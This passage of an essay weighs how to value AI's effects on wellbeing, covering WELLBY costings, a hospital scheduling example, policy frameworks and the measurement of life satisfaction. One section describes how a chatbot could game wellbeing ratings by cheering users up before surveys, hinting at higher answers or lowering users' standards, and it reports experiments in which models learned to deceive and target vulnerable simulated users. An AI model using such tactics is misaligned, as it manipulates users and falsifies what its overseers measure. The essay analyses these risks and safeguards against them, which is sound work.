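| Life satisfaction and loneliness | Perhaps, but the effects may be too small to detect |
| Unemployment and underemployment | For the offices' own staff, but hardly for the whole country |
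| Confidence in the civil service | Only in part, because news about the system reaches everyone |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Not by comparing offices, but engineers could estimate them from electricity use |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | No |
| Healthy life expectancy, homicides, biodiversity | No |

If a lottery decides which offices get the AI system, and 60% of claimants are satisfied at those offices compared with 50% at the others, the system probably caused the difference. National statistics would hardly show it. If the claimants at the offices with AI make up 1% of the people in a national survey, a rise of 10 percentage points among them raises the national figure by only 0.1 points, while a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

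Some national indicators may still matter for AI as a whole, even if the government can't attribute changes in them to this system. If thousands of firms replace staff with AI, wealth may become more concentrated even though no single purchase has a visible effect. The national figures would show this change, and researchers would then have to find out how much of it AI caused, for example by comparing regions or industries that adopted AI at different times. A government therefore needs national indicators to notice broad changes and trials to judge particular systems.

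### The price of a WELLBY

A trial may show that a system saves money but makes people less satisfied with their lives. To compare the two, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The value of a change is

number of people × change in life satisfaction × years × £13,000.

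If a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, each participant's gain is worth £2,600 a year. An effect that lasts six months counts for half as much as one of the same size that lasts a year.

The £13,000 figure is the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to HM Treasury's background paper on the guidance, the lower figure is meant to be consistent with the value the government already places on a year of good health. The upper figure comes from research on how much money people would give up for a more satisfying life. Like the value of a statistical life, the value of a WELLBY has to be estimated because there is no market price for it.

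The £13,000 figure is still the official value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging whether spending is worthwhile, tells officials to take the latest figure from the wellbeing guidance. In June, an MP asked whether that guidance would change. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 document and announced no new value, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The £13,000 is in 2019 prices, so officials have to convert other costs and savings to 2019 prices before comparing them with it.

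### A worked example

A public hospital is considering an AI system that schedules shifts for 1,000 workers. It would save £1 million a year, in 2019 prices, by matching staff more closely to the number of patients. But shifts would become less predictable, and a trial suggests that workers' life satisfaction would fall by 0.1 points.

The workers would lose 100 WELLBYs a year (1,000 × 0.1). At £13,000 each, that loss is worth £1.3 million, so the system does £300,000 more harm than good. At £10,000 each, the loss is worth £1 million and the system breaks even. The table shows the net benefit for falls of other sizes.

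| Fall in life satisfaction | At £10,000 per WELLBY | At £13,000 | At £16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +£1.0 million | +£1.0 million | +£1.0 million |
| 0.05 | +£0.5 million | +£0.35 million | +£0.2 million |
| 0.1 | 0 | −£0.3 million | −£0.6 million |
| 0.2 | −£1.0 million | −£1.6 million | −£2.2 million |

The Green Book recommends calculating a switching value, the point at which the decision changes. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the switching value is a fall of £1 million / (1,000 × £13,000), or about 0.077 points. The hospital should reject the system if the true fall is larger and accept it if the fall is smaller.

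The hospital can't measure life satisfaction this precisely. If the trial compared its 1,000 workers with 1,000 similar workers elsewhere, and life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2 points, a measured fall of 0.1 would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.28 to a rise of about 0.08. The result could be anything from a net loss of £2.6 million to a net gain of £2 million. By the rule of thumb for trials, researchers would need about 6,400 people in each group to detect a fall of 0.1, and about 120,000 to distinguish it from the switching value of 0.077. Surveying the same workers before and after the change would reduce these numbers, but probably not by enough for one hospital.

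The Treasury's guidance advises caution about small changes in life satisfaction for similar reasons. It treats estimates for minor events, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, as less reliable than estimates for a change in someone's situation, such as losing a job. A new shift pattern falls between the two, because it affects people every week but they may get used to it. If the fall of 0.1 lasted only six months, the loss in the first year would be £650,000 and the system would pass.

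The calculation would be more reliable if several hospitals ran the trial together. Even an imprecise answer is useful, because it shows that a loss too small to notice in one person can matter when it affects 1,000 people. Without a price for life satisfaction, officials might count the £1 million but not the effect on the workers.

But the £1 million could also buy wellbeing. The Treasury's guidance includes an illustrative 12-week support programme for patients that costs £550 per person and produces one WELLBY for every £1,000 spent. If the hospital spent its savings on a programme that effective, patients would gain 1,000 WELLBYs, ten times what the workers lost. Real programmes may achieve much less, but this is still a serious argument for productivity. But the hospital would have to spend the money that way, and the workers would still be worse off.

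### Have wellbeing frameworks changed decisions?

The UN experts admit that earlier alternatives to GDP have had limited influence on policy. They argue that such measures last when governments build them into budgets and other routine business, and name New Zealand and the United Kingdom among their examples. The record in both countries is less encouraging than the experts imply.

New Zealand's government presented its first Wellbeing Budget in 2019. It chose its priorities partly with a set of wellbeing indicators and put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health. In 2020 parliament required governments to state their wellbeing objectives in each budget. The framework probably helped make mental health a priority, but an official inquiry had already called for better services in 2018, so the government might have spent the money anyway. The larger budget also didn't guarantee quick results, because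 new services needed trained staff who were hard to find.

Government commitments to wellbeing can easily change with the party in power. In New Zealand, a new coalition dropped the Wellbeing Budget label after the 2023 election. Parliament made community wellbeing part of local councils' legal purpose in 2002, removed it in 2012 and restored it in 2019. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to remove it again.

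Wales has gone further by putting long-term wellbeing into law. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to work towards seven goals and created a commissioner to advise them. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, even though a planning inspector had recommended it. The commissioner had argued that the road was incompatible with the act. This is the best-known case in which a wellbeing law may have changed a major decision, though Drakeford also said that Wales could not afford the road.

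The Welsh act is also hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it against a school closure, a High Court judge refused permission for that part of the case and described the act as deliberately vague and aspirational. If a Welsh council bought an AI system that made its staff miserable, the commissioner could criticise the purchase, but the staff would probably struggle to challenge it in court under the act.

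The UK government has collected a great deal of data on wellbeing, but there is less evidence that the data have changed decisions. The ONS, the national statistics office, expanded its wellbeing measures from 44 to 60 in 2023. Since May 2026 it has updated the full set once a year and a shorter list of seven every quarter. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which contributed to the Treasury's guidance and explained it to officials in Hey's *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book* (2021), closed in April 2024.

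The guidance also gives the WELLBY a limited role. Officials should first look for an established method of valuing an effect, then for market prices, and then for evidence from people's choices. They turn to life satisfaction only if these are missing or unreliable. This helps avoid counting the same benefit twice, but many proposals therefore never involve a WELLBY calculation. Some proposals must include an assessment of their effect on economic growth, and the Green Book describes higher labour productivity as a typical aim of government policy.

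Reliance on benefit-cost ratios, which compare a project's benefits with its costs in money, is also a practical obstacle. These ratios leave out any effect on wellbeing that nobody has priced. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* acknowledges that decision-makers have put too much weight on them, and the Treasury has promised to make clear that a ratio below one doesn't automatically mean poor value. If officials follow that advice, they may take unpriced effects on workers more seriously.

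These countries' experience suggests that a wellbeing framework can help a sympathetic government justify a decision but rarely forces a reluctant one to change course. The main AI plans published in 2025 set targets for computing power and adoption, not for health or control over work, and adding a page of wellbeing indicators would probably change little. Requiring a trial before a large purchase, and a public explanation if workers or users turn out worse off, would make the results harder to ignore.

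### Growth first, with redistribution

Some people would prefer to let AI raise output as fast as possible and then share the proceeds. Money is flexible. One family might use an extra £1,000 to work fewer hours and another to repair its roof, and no official has to decide for them. Taxes and benefits are also familiar tools, while policies that aim directly at life satisfaction are still experimental. Growth has a good record of meeting basic needs, especially in poor countries.

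On this view, governments should judge an AI policy by output and correct the distribution afterwards. The Green Book already offers a way to take distribution into account. Officials can multiply each group's gain or loss by

(median income / the group's income)^1.3.

A gain of £1 million then counts as about £410,000 if it goes to people with twice the median income, and about £2.5 million if it goes to people with half the median income. The case for the scheduling system would be much weaker if a private company ran the hospital and its wealthy owners kept the savings.

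Redistribution helps only if governments carry it out, and none has yet made transfers as large as Anthropic's extreme scenario would require. Money is also a poor remedy for some losses. Benefit payments could have fed the handloom weavers, but would not have restored their control over their working day.

### GDP alongside other indicators

The UN experts want to keep GDP and add measures of what it misses. Their co-chair, Kaushik Basu, says in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that moving beyond GDP "does not mean eschewing economic growth". A government that took this approach to AI would still welcome higher productivity, but it would also check whether loneliness, poverty or trust was getting worse.

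This position fits the evidence that output and wellbeing usually rise together in the long run but can diverge for decades or for particular groups. But it leaves the hardest choices open. If an AI policy raises incomes by 5% and loneliness by 2%, the list of indicators doesn't show whether the policy is a success. Governments can also ignore inconvenient figures, as they often have.

A government could make this approach firmer by setting minimum standards. It could commit in advance to redesigning any public AI system that leaves its users or staff worse off by more than a set amount, whatever the savings. It would then have to defend a single limit in public instead of choosing its favourite indicator afterwards.

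### Post-growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies competing for profit in a growth-oriented economy are unlikely to build AI that serves wellbeing, equality and a healthy environment, however well engineers solve the technical problems. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should pursue these goals instead of GDP growth.

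One proposal is that AI policy should satisfice, which means reaching an adequate level in several areas at once rather than maximizing any one of them. It draws on the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, whose inner ring marks the minimum people need, such as health, education and work, and whose outer ring marks environmental limits, such as a stable climate. A good AI policy would bring everyone above the minimum without exceeding the environmental limits. In the proposal's hypothetical example, AI improves health and education but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion, so it would fail this test even if it raised GDP.

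O'Neill and colleagues recommend limits on the energy or computing power that AI may use, because efficiency alone may not reduce consumption. If each request to a chatbot needs half as much electricity but people make three times as many requests, total use rises by 50%. They also suggest shorter working hours, limits on income or wealth, and guaranteed jobs in fields such as care and environmental repair. They would turn the leading AI laboratories into non-profits, and they favor AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

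Some of these ideas rest on better evidence than others. The researchers compared 417 occupations. In 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying, but in estimates from 2023 this pattern had weakened or reversed. That supports their concern that AI may take over work people value, although exposure to AI doesn't mean a job will disappear. Shorter hours would also spare workers the loss of rest that came with early industrialization.

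The case against growth itself is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues say that more income doesn't significantly improve wellbeing once people's needs are met, but this is still disputed in the debate over the Easterlin paradox. Growth in rich countries can also benefit poorer ones, for example by paying for research into new medicines. A strict limit on computing could slow that research along with less useful work.

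They also warn that building general AI in a growth-oriented economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This confuses a policy target with a training objective. The economy affects which systems companies build and sell. That is reason enough for concern, but it doesn't follow that the systems will pursue growth as a goal.

### What each position would do with the scheduling system

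The system saves the hospital £1,000 per worker, but each worker loses wellbeing worth £1,300, at £13,000 per WELLBY. People who put growth first would tell the hospital to install the system and compensate the staff, but even all the savings would not be enough to compensate them fully.

A hospital that followed several indicators would try to redesign the system. Suppose it let workers block out days they can't work, and this reduced the savings by £200,000 but halved the fall in life satisfaction. The remaining savings of £800,000 would then outweigh the remaining fall in life satisfaction, valued at £650,000.

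A post-growth hospital might use the savings to give workers time off. If an hour of work costs £20, savings of £1 million would pay for 50,000 hours off, or about an hour a week for each worker with no loss of pay. The WELLBY formula doesn't show whether that hour would make up for less predictable shifts. The workers could judge that better than the Treasury, and the hospital could let them choose between the money, the redesign and the time.

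## Can a wellbeing target be gamed, and who decides what counts as living well?

The hospital's decision about its scheduling system depends on how 1,000 workers rate their lives from 0 to 10. Critics doubt that such ratings are reliable, and warn that AI systems could learn to raise them without improving anyone's life. Others object that nobody should set targets for how other people live, or that slower growth would harm future generations more than it would help people today.

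### Do people get used to harm?

Workers whose shifts become unpredictable may be less satisfied for a few months and then recover, even if their shifts stay unpredictable. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues looked for this kind of adaptation in twenty rounds of a German survey. The data were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoffs, but men adapted little to unemployment. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany and found little adaptation to poverty either.

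Life satisfaction surveys should therefore keep registering the harm if AI leaves people poor or out of work. They are more likely to miss losses that people can get used to, though people often adapt less than is commonly believed. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) reject the popular claim that people paralysed in accidents soon return to their old level of happiness. In the 1978 study usually cited for this claim, accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group.

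Sen's concern about deprived people who learn to want little applies to what people choose as well as how they feel. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Ingrid Robeyns reviews the evidence in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. In a study of people born in Britain in 1970, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed in full-time education at 16 when they had the option. But research in poorer countries gives the idea only limited support, and outsiders can mistake a sensible compromise for resignation.

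Suppose a pupil lets an AI write every essay and gradually stops wanting to write well. She may be as satisfied as ever. Whether she is worse off depends on whether knowledge and skill are good in themselves or contentment is all that matters. A school that values knowledge and skill in themselves can test her writing as well as ask how she feels. Researchers can also measure health and income directly. Autonomy is harder to check, because people who have got used to having little control may also report that they have enough.

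### Do people change how they use the scale?

Ratings can also stay the same because people change what they mean by them. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, distinguishes this from adaptation. Someone who adapts to a bad job feels better, whereas someone who rescales may feel as bad as before but give a higher number because their idea of the best possible life has become more modest.

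Prati and Senik describe rescaling with the equation

r = (h − k) / d,

where r is the rating a person gives, h is their satisfaction measured on the original scale, k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved and d is how much the scale has stretched. Suppose a man rates his life at 7. Over the next year he drifts away from his friends and talks mostly to a chatbot, and his satisfaction falls to 6.3. If his idea of the best possible life has also shrunk by a tenth, d is 0.9 and he reports 6.3/0.9, which is 7 again. A survey would show no harm.

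An easy correction is to ask him to rate last year's life as well. If he remembers it accurately, he now rates it 7/0.9, or about 7.8, which reveals the decline. Prati and Senik applied this method to several countries. Ukrainians' average rating was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected rating fell by almost two points. France's ordinary ratings for 2020, a year of lockdowns, were among the highest on record, but its corrected ratings fell that year.

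For the United States, the correction favours the defenders of growth. Between 1959 and 2008, reported satisfaction showed no clear trend while GDP per person almost tripled. Corrected satisfaction at least roughly doubled over the same period, so the Easterlin paradox disappears.

The American result is hard to take at face value. In one version, a point on the scale meant 2.4 times as much in 2008 as in 1959. The average American of 1959, who reported 6.6, would have scored about 2.7 on the 2008 scale, and hardly any country reports an average that low today. The method also relies on memory. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that when Prati and Senik compared 11,056 Germans' ratings over a decade with what they later remembered, present feelings had influenced the memories. To allow for such errors, Prati and Senik asked Americans to recall a rating from two weeks earlier. The answers were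 0.12 points too low on average, and the researchers assumed the same error over five years. If the real error is larger, it accumulates with every step of the calculation, although corrected satisfaction still rises when they assume an error five times as large.

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tested for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If the scale has stretched, an event that causes the same unhappiness as before should now lower people's ratings by less. In German data from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five life events, including unemployment and bereavement, fell by about 35%. The events may also have become easier to bear, though Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was. A post titled *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes checking whether ratings have become worse at predicting big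 life decisions, as they should if the scale has stretched. Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has conclusively separated rescaling from adaptation.

Random assignment solves part of the problem, because a war or a pandemic that changes people's standards affects both groups in a trial. But it can't remove a change in standards that the AI itself causes. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contact. Their friendships may have got worse, or they may have judged the same friendships more strictly.

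Uncertainty about the scale affects the estimated size of an effect more than its direction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers without assuming that the steps between ratings are exactly equal. The direction of an effect rarely changed, but comparisons of effect sizes were unreliable. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews to challenge the assumptions behind ordinary analysis of the ratings. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues) put questions with the same objective answer for everyone to about 3,350 people, and found that groups differ in how they use scales.

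The measurement objection therefore weakens the WELLBY more than it weakens trials that compare two systems. A hospital can learn from a large enough trial that unpredictable shifts make its workers less satisfied. But it should be much less confident that the loss is worth £1.3 million rather than £900,000, and its decision depends on that difference.

### How a chatbot could raise the score without improving lives

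Suppose a company asks users of a companion chatbot at the end of each conversation to rate their lives, and trains the chatbot to raise the ratings. Many of the users are lonely. The chatbot could raise the ratings by helping them make friends, which is slow and often fails. It could also tell jokes just before the survey, hint that most people in their position would answer 7, or persuade them that hardly anyone has close friends. Those tactics change users' mood, answers or standards, but leave them as lonely as before. As with the GPT-4o update, training could encourage such tactics without anyone intending it.

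The table gives hypothetical average effects.

| What the chatbot does | Rating straight after the conversation | Rating a month later | Hours a week with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps users make friends | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Cheers users up before the survey | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints at a higher answer | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers users' standards | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

If a company trains a chatbot on users' immediate ratings, the chatbot learns to cheer them up. If an outside body surveys users' wellbeing a month later instead, jokes and hints for a good rating no longer help, but the chatbot can score best by getting users to expect less from their lives. The company can prevent this by adding a second measure with a minimum level, such as a rule that users' time with friends must not fall. Helping users make friends then scores highest. But a chatbot could learn to satisfy this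 rule by nagging users into socialising they don't enjoy, so the company would need to keep checking for new tactics.

It could also keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the result. This is probably the best safeguard, because a chatbot has little chance to learn to influence a measure that never affects its reward. The safeguard is weaker if managers use the same measure to choose between versions, because part of the winning version's lead is then likely to be error, as with minutes of use. If error and true benefit vary equally, error adds about 0.4 standard deviations to the winning version's score on average when managers compare two versions, and about 1.8 when they compare 100.

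Experiments with a simpler reward, user feedback, suggest that a wellbeing target could be gamed. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else. An average score or a few spot checks would probably miss this, so there is good reason to set minimum levels for vulnerable groups as well as for the whole population.

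Ruan and colleagues want affected people and regulators to help set the minimum levels, so that the company using a system doesn't decide alone. They also warn against letting an AI maximise a single flourishing score. Yet they suggest that in a future of abundance, the weight on flourishing in an AI's reward should approach 1, which would come close to maximising such a score.

Changing someone's standards isn't always manipulation. A therapist may help a perfectionist expect less of themselves, and can explain how the treatment works. A rough test for a chatbot is whether its tactic would still work if the user knew about it. Hinting that users should rate their wellbeing higher would probably fail this test, while helping them make friends would pass.

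The risk of gaming is a convincing argument against training AI on a single wellbeing score, but a much weaker one against using wellbeing to judge a finished system, if that system had no chance to learn from the measure. Engagement can also be gamed, so the risk is no reason to prefer engagement as a target.

### Does a wellbeing target impose one view of the good life?

People can spend extra income as they choose, whereas a wellbeing target requires someone to decide what counts as wellbeing. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, defends the liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. It criticizes Sen's use of adaptive preferences to question those choices as dangerously paternalistic.

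A chatbot trained to treat friendship as part of a good life might keep pushing a contented hermit towards company. But an income target also favours some ways of living over others. Because GDP leaves out unpaid childcare, a government that aims only at GDP has a reason to discourage parents from staying at home. Measuring wellbeing is also less intrusive than enforcing it, because publishing figures on loneliness doesn't force anyone to make friends.

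One way to avoid imposing a view is to build AI that gives people whatever they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most alignment work already takes this approach and that it is mistaken. Developers often infer preferences from choices, using a formula in which

the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU),

where U is the option's expected value to the person and β is how reliably they choose the better option. If someone chooses another video over going to bed nine times out of ten, the formula makes the video better for them by ln(9)/β, however much they regret it in the morning. More realistic models can allow for some mistakes, but developers then have to decide which choices are mistakes.

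Some preferences don't fit on a single scale. Someone torn between nursing and music as careers may still be torn if the nursing salary rises by £100. If the two careers had been equal in value, the extra £100 would have made nursing the better choice. A formula that gives each career one number can't represent this kind of hard choice.

Preferences also change, and an AI that tries to satisfy current preferences may shift them towards whatever is easy to provide, as when a chatbot lowers its users' standards. Developers could aim at what people would want if they were better informed, but more information doesn't settle every case. Someone who takes up religion or adapts to an oppressive workplace may come to want different things without learning any new facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious rule for separating legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

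Adding up many people's preferences brings further problems. Most users might say they'd enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but their answers don't show whether this is fair to the writers. And if most raters fail to notice an antisemitic stereotype, a model that learns from the majority's ratings will treat it as harmless.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It also lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people. By this standard, the model that told a simulated user in ImpactBench to turn down a job was a poor assistant, even though the user had demanded an answer.

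This is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, because a good assistant serves its user's purposes instead of trying to optimise their life. But someone still has to write the standards. The Gradient suggests that communities could give AI systems different constitutions, the written principles that guide a model's training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a constitution, which Anthropic then used to train a model.

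Democratic standards have weaknesses too. Robeyns points out that people who have learned to expect little may leave important things off their list of what counts as living well. A community's majority can also impose its views on the other members. For example, a religious school might choose an AI that reflects its faith, but one of its pupils might want to talk through doubts about it.

The user of a personal chatbot should have most of the say in what counts as living well, and should be free to switch to another system. But users can't settle everything individually, because one person's choices may harm others, and hospital workers may not be free to refuse their employer's scheduling software. Public minimum standards for things like health and safety are easier to defend than a target for everyone's total wellbeing, because they leave people free to disagree about what else makes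 a life good.

### Does putting wellbeing first cost future generations too much?

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should give great weight to sustainable growth because its benefits compound. He notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Unlike GDP, his measure of wealth includes leisure, unpaid household work and the environment, and he wants growth to respect human rights. He also thinks people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today.

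Suppose safeguards on AI reduce growth from 2% to 1.8% a year in a country where income starts at $60,000 per person. The last column uses the earlier estimate that life satisfaction rises by 0.8 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income.

| Years from now | Income at 2% growth | Income at 1.8% growth | Difference in income | Predicted difference in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
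| 30 | $109,000 | $102,000 | −6% | −0.05 |
| 100 | $435,000 | $357,000 | −18% | −0.16 |
| 200 | $3.15 million | $2.13 million | −32% | −0.31 |

Suppose the safeguards also keep everyone's life satisfaction 0.1 points higher than it would otherwise be. The yearly loss from slower growth exceeds that gain after about 64 years. If the population stays constant, the cumulative loss exceeds the cumulative gain after about 127 years. If Prati and Senik are right that the scale has stretched, growth may raise satisfaction more than estimated here, and the loss would exceed the gain sooner.

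Discounting, which gives each year's wellbeing slightly less weight than the previous year's, can reverse the result. The safeguards are worthwhile at any discount rate above about 1.6% a year. Cowen has a strong case against caring less about people simply because they will live later. But a better reason to discount is that today's policy may eventually make no difference. A 2% chance each year that this happens has the same effect on the calculation as a 2% discount rate.

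The assumption that safeguards slow growth permanently matters even more. Many safeguards would probably make the economy slightly smaller without changing its later growth rate. If they permanently reduced income by 1%, the formula predicts a loss of only 0.008 points a year, far less than the gain of 0.1. British history is somewhat reassuring. On Allen's figures, output per worker grew faster between 1830 and 1860, when Parliament limited hours in textile mills, than in the previous 30 years, though it might have grown faster still without the limits. Cowen's argument is much stronger against rules that slow research, because delaying one discovery can delay others that build on it.

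Distribution also matters, because the people who gain from compound growth in a rich country will mostly be much richer than those it harms today. Hand-spinners who died before prosperity came gained nothing from it. Under an AI policy, a displaced call-centre worker could similarly have to make sacrifices for people with several times the worker's income. This reply is weaker where growth would lift future people out of poverty.

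Finally, anyone who refuses to discount the future must count permanent harms in full. Suppose faster AI development adds 0.2 percentage points to growth but also risks a permanent loss of human control over governments and the economy, which would lower life satisfaction by 3 points. In the hundredth year, the extra growth raises life satisfaction by 0.16 points, so a risk of about 5% would offset it. Cowen's requirement that growth be sustainable already takes such harms into account, so his disagreement with advocates of caution is partly about how likely they are.
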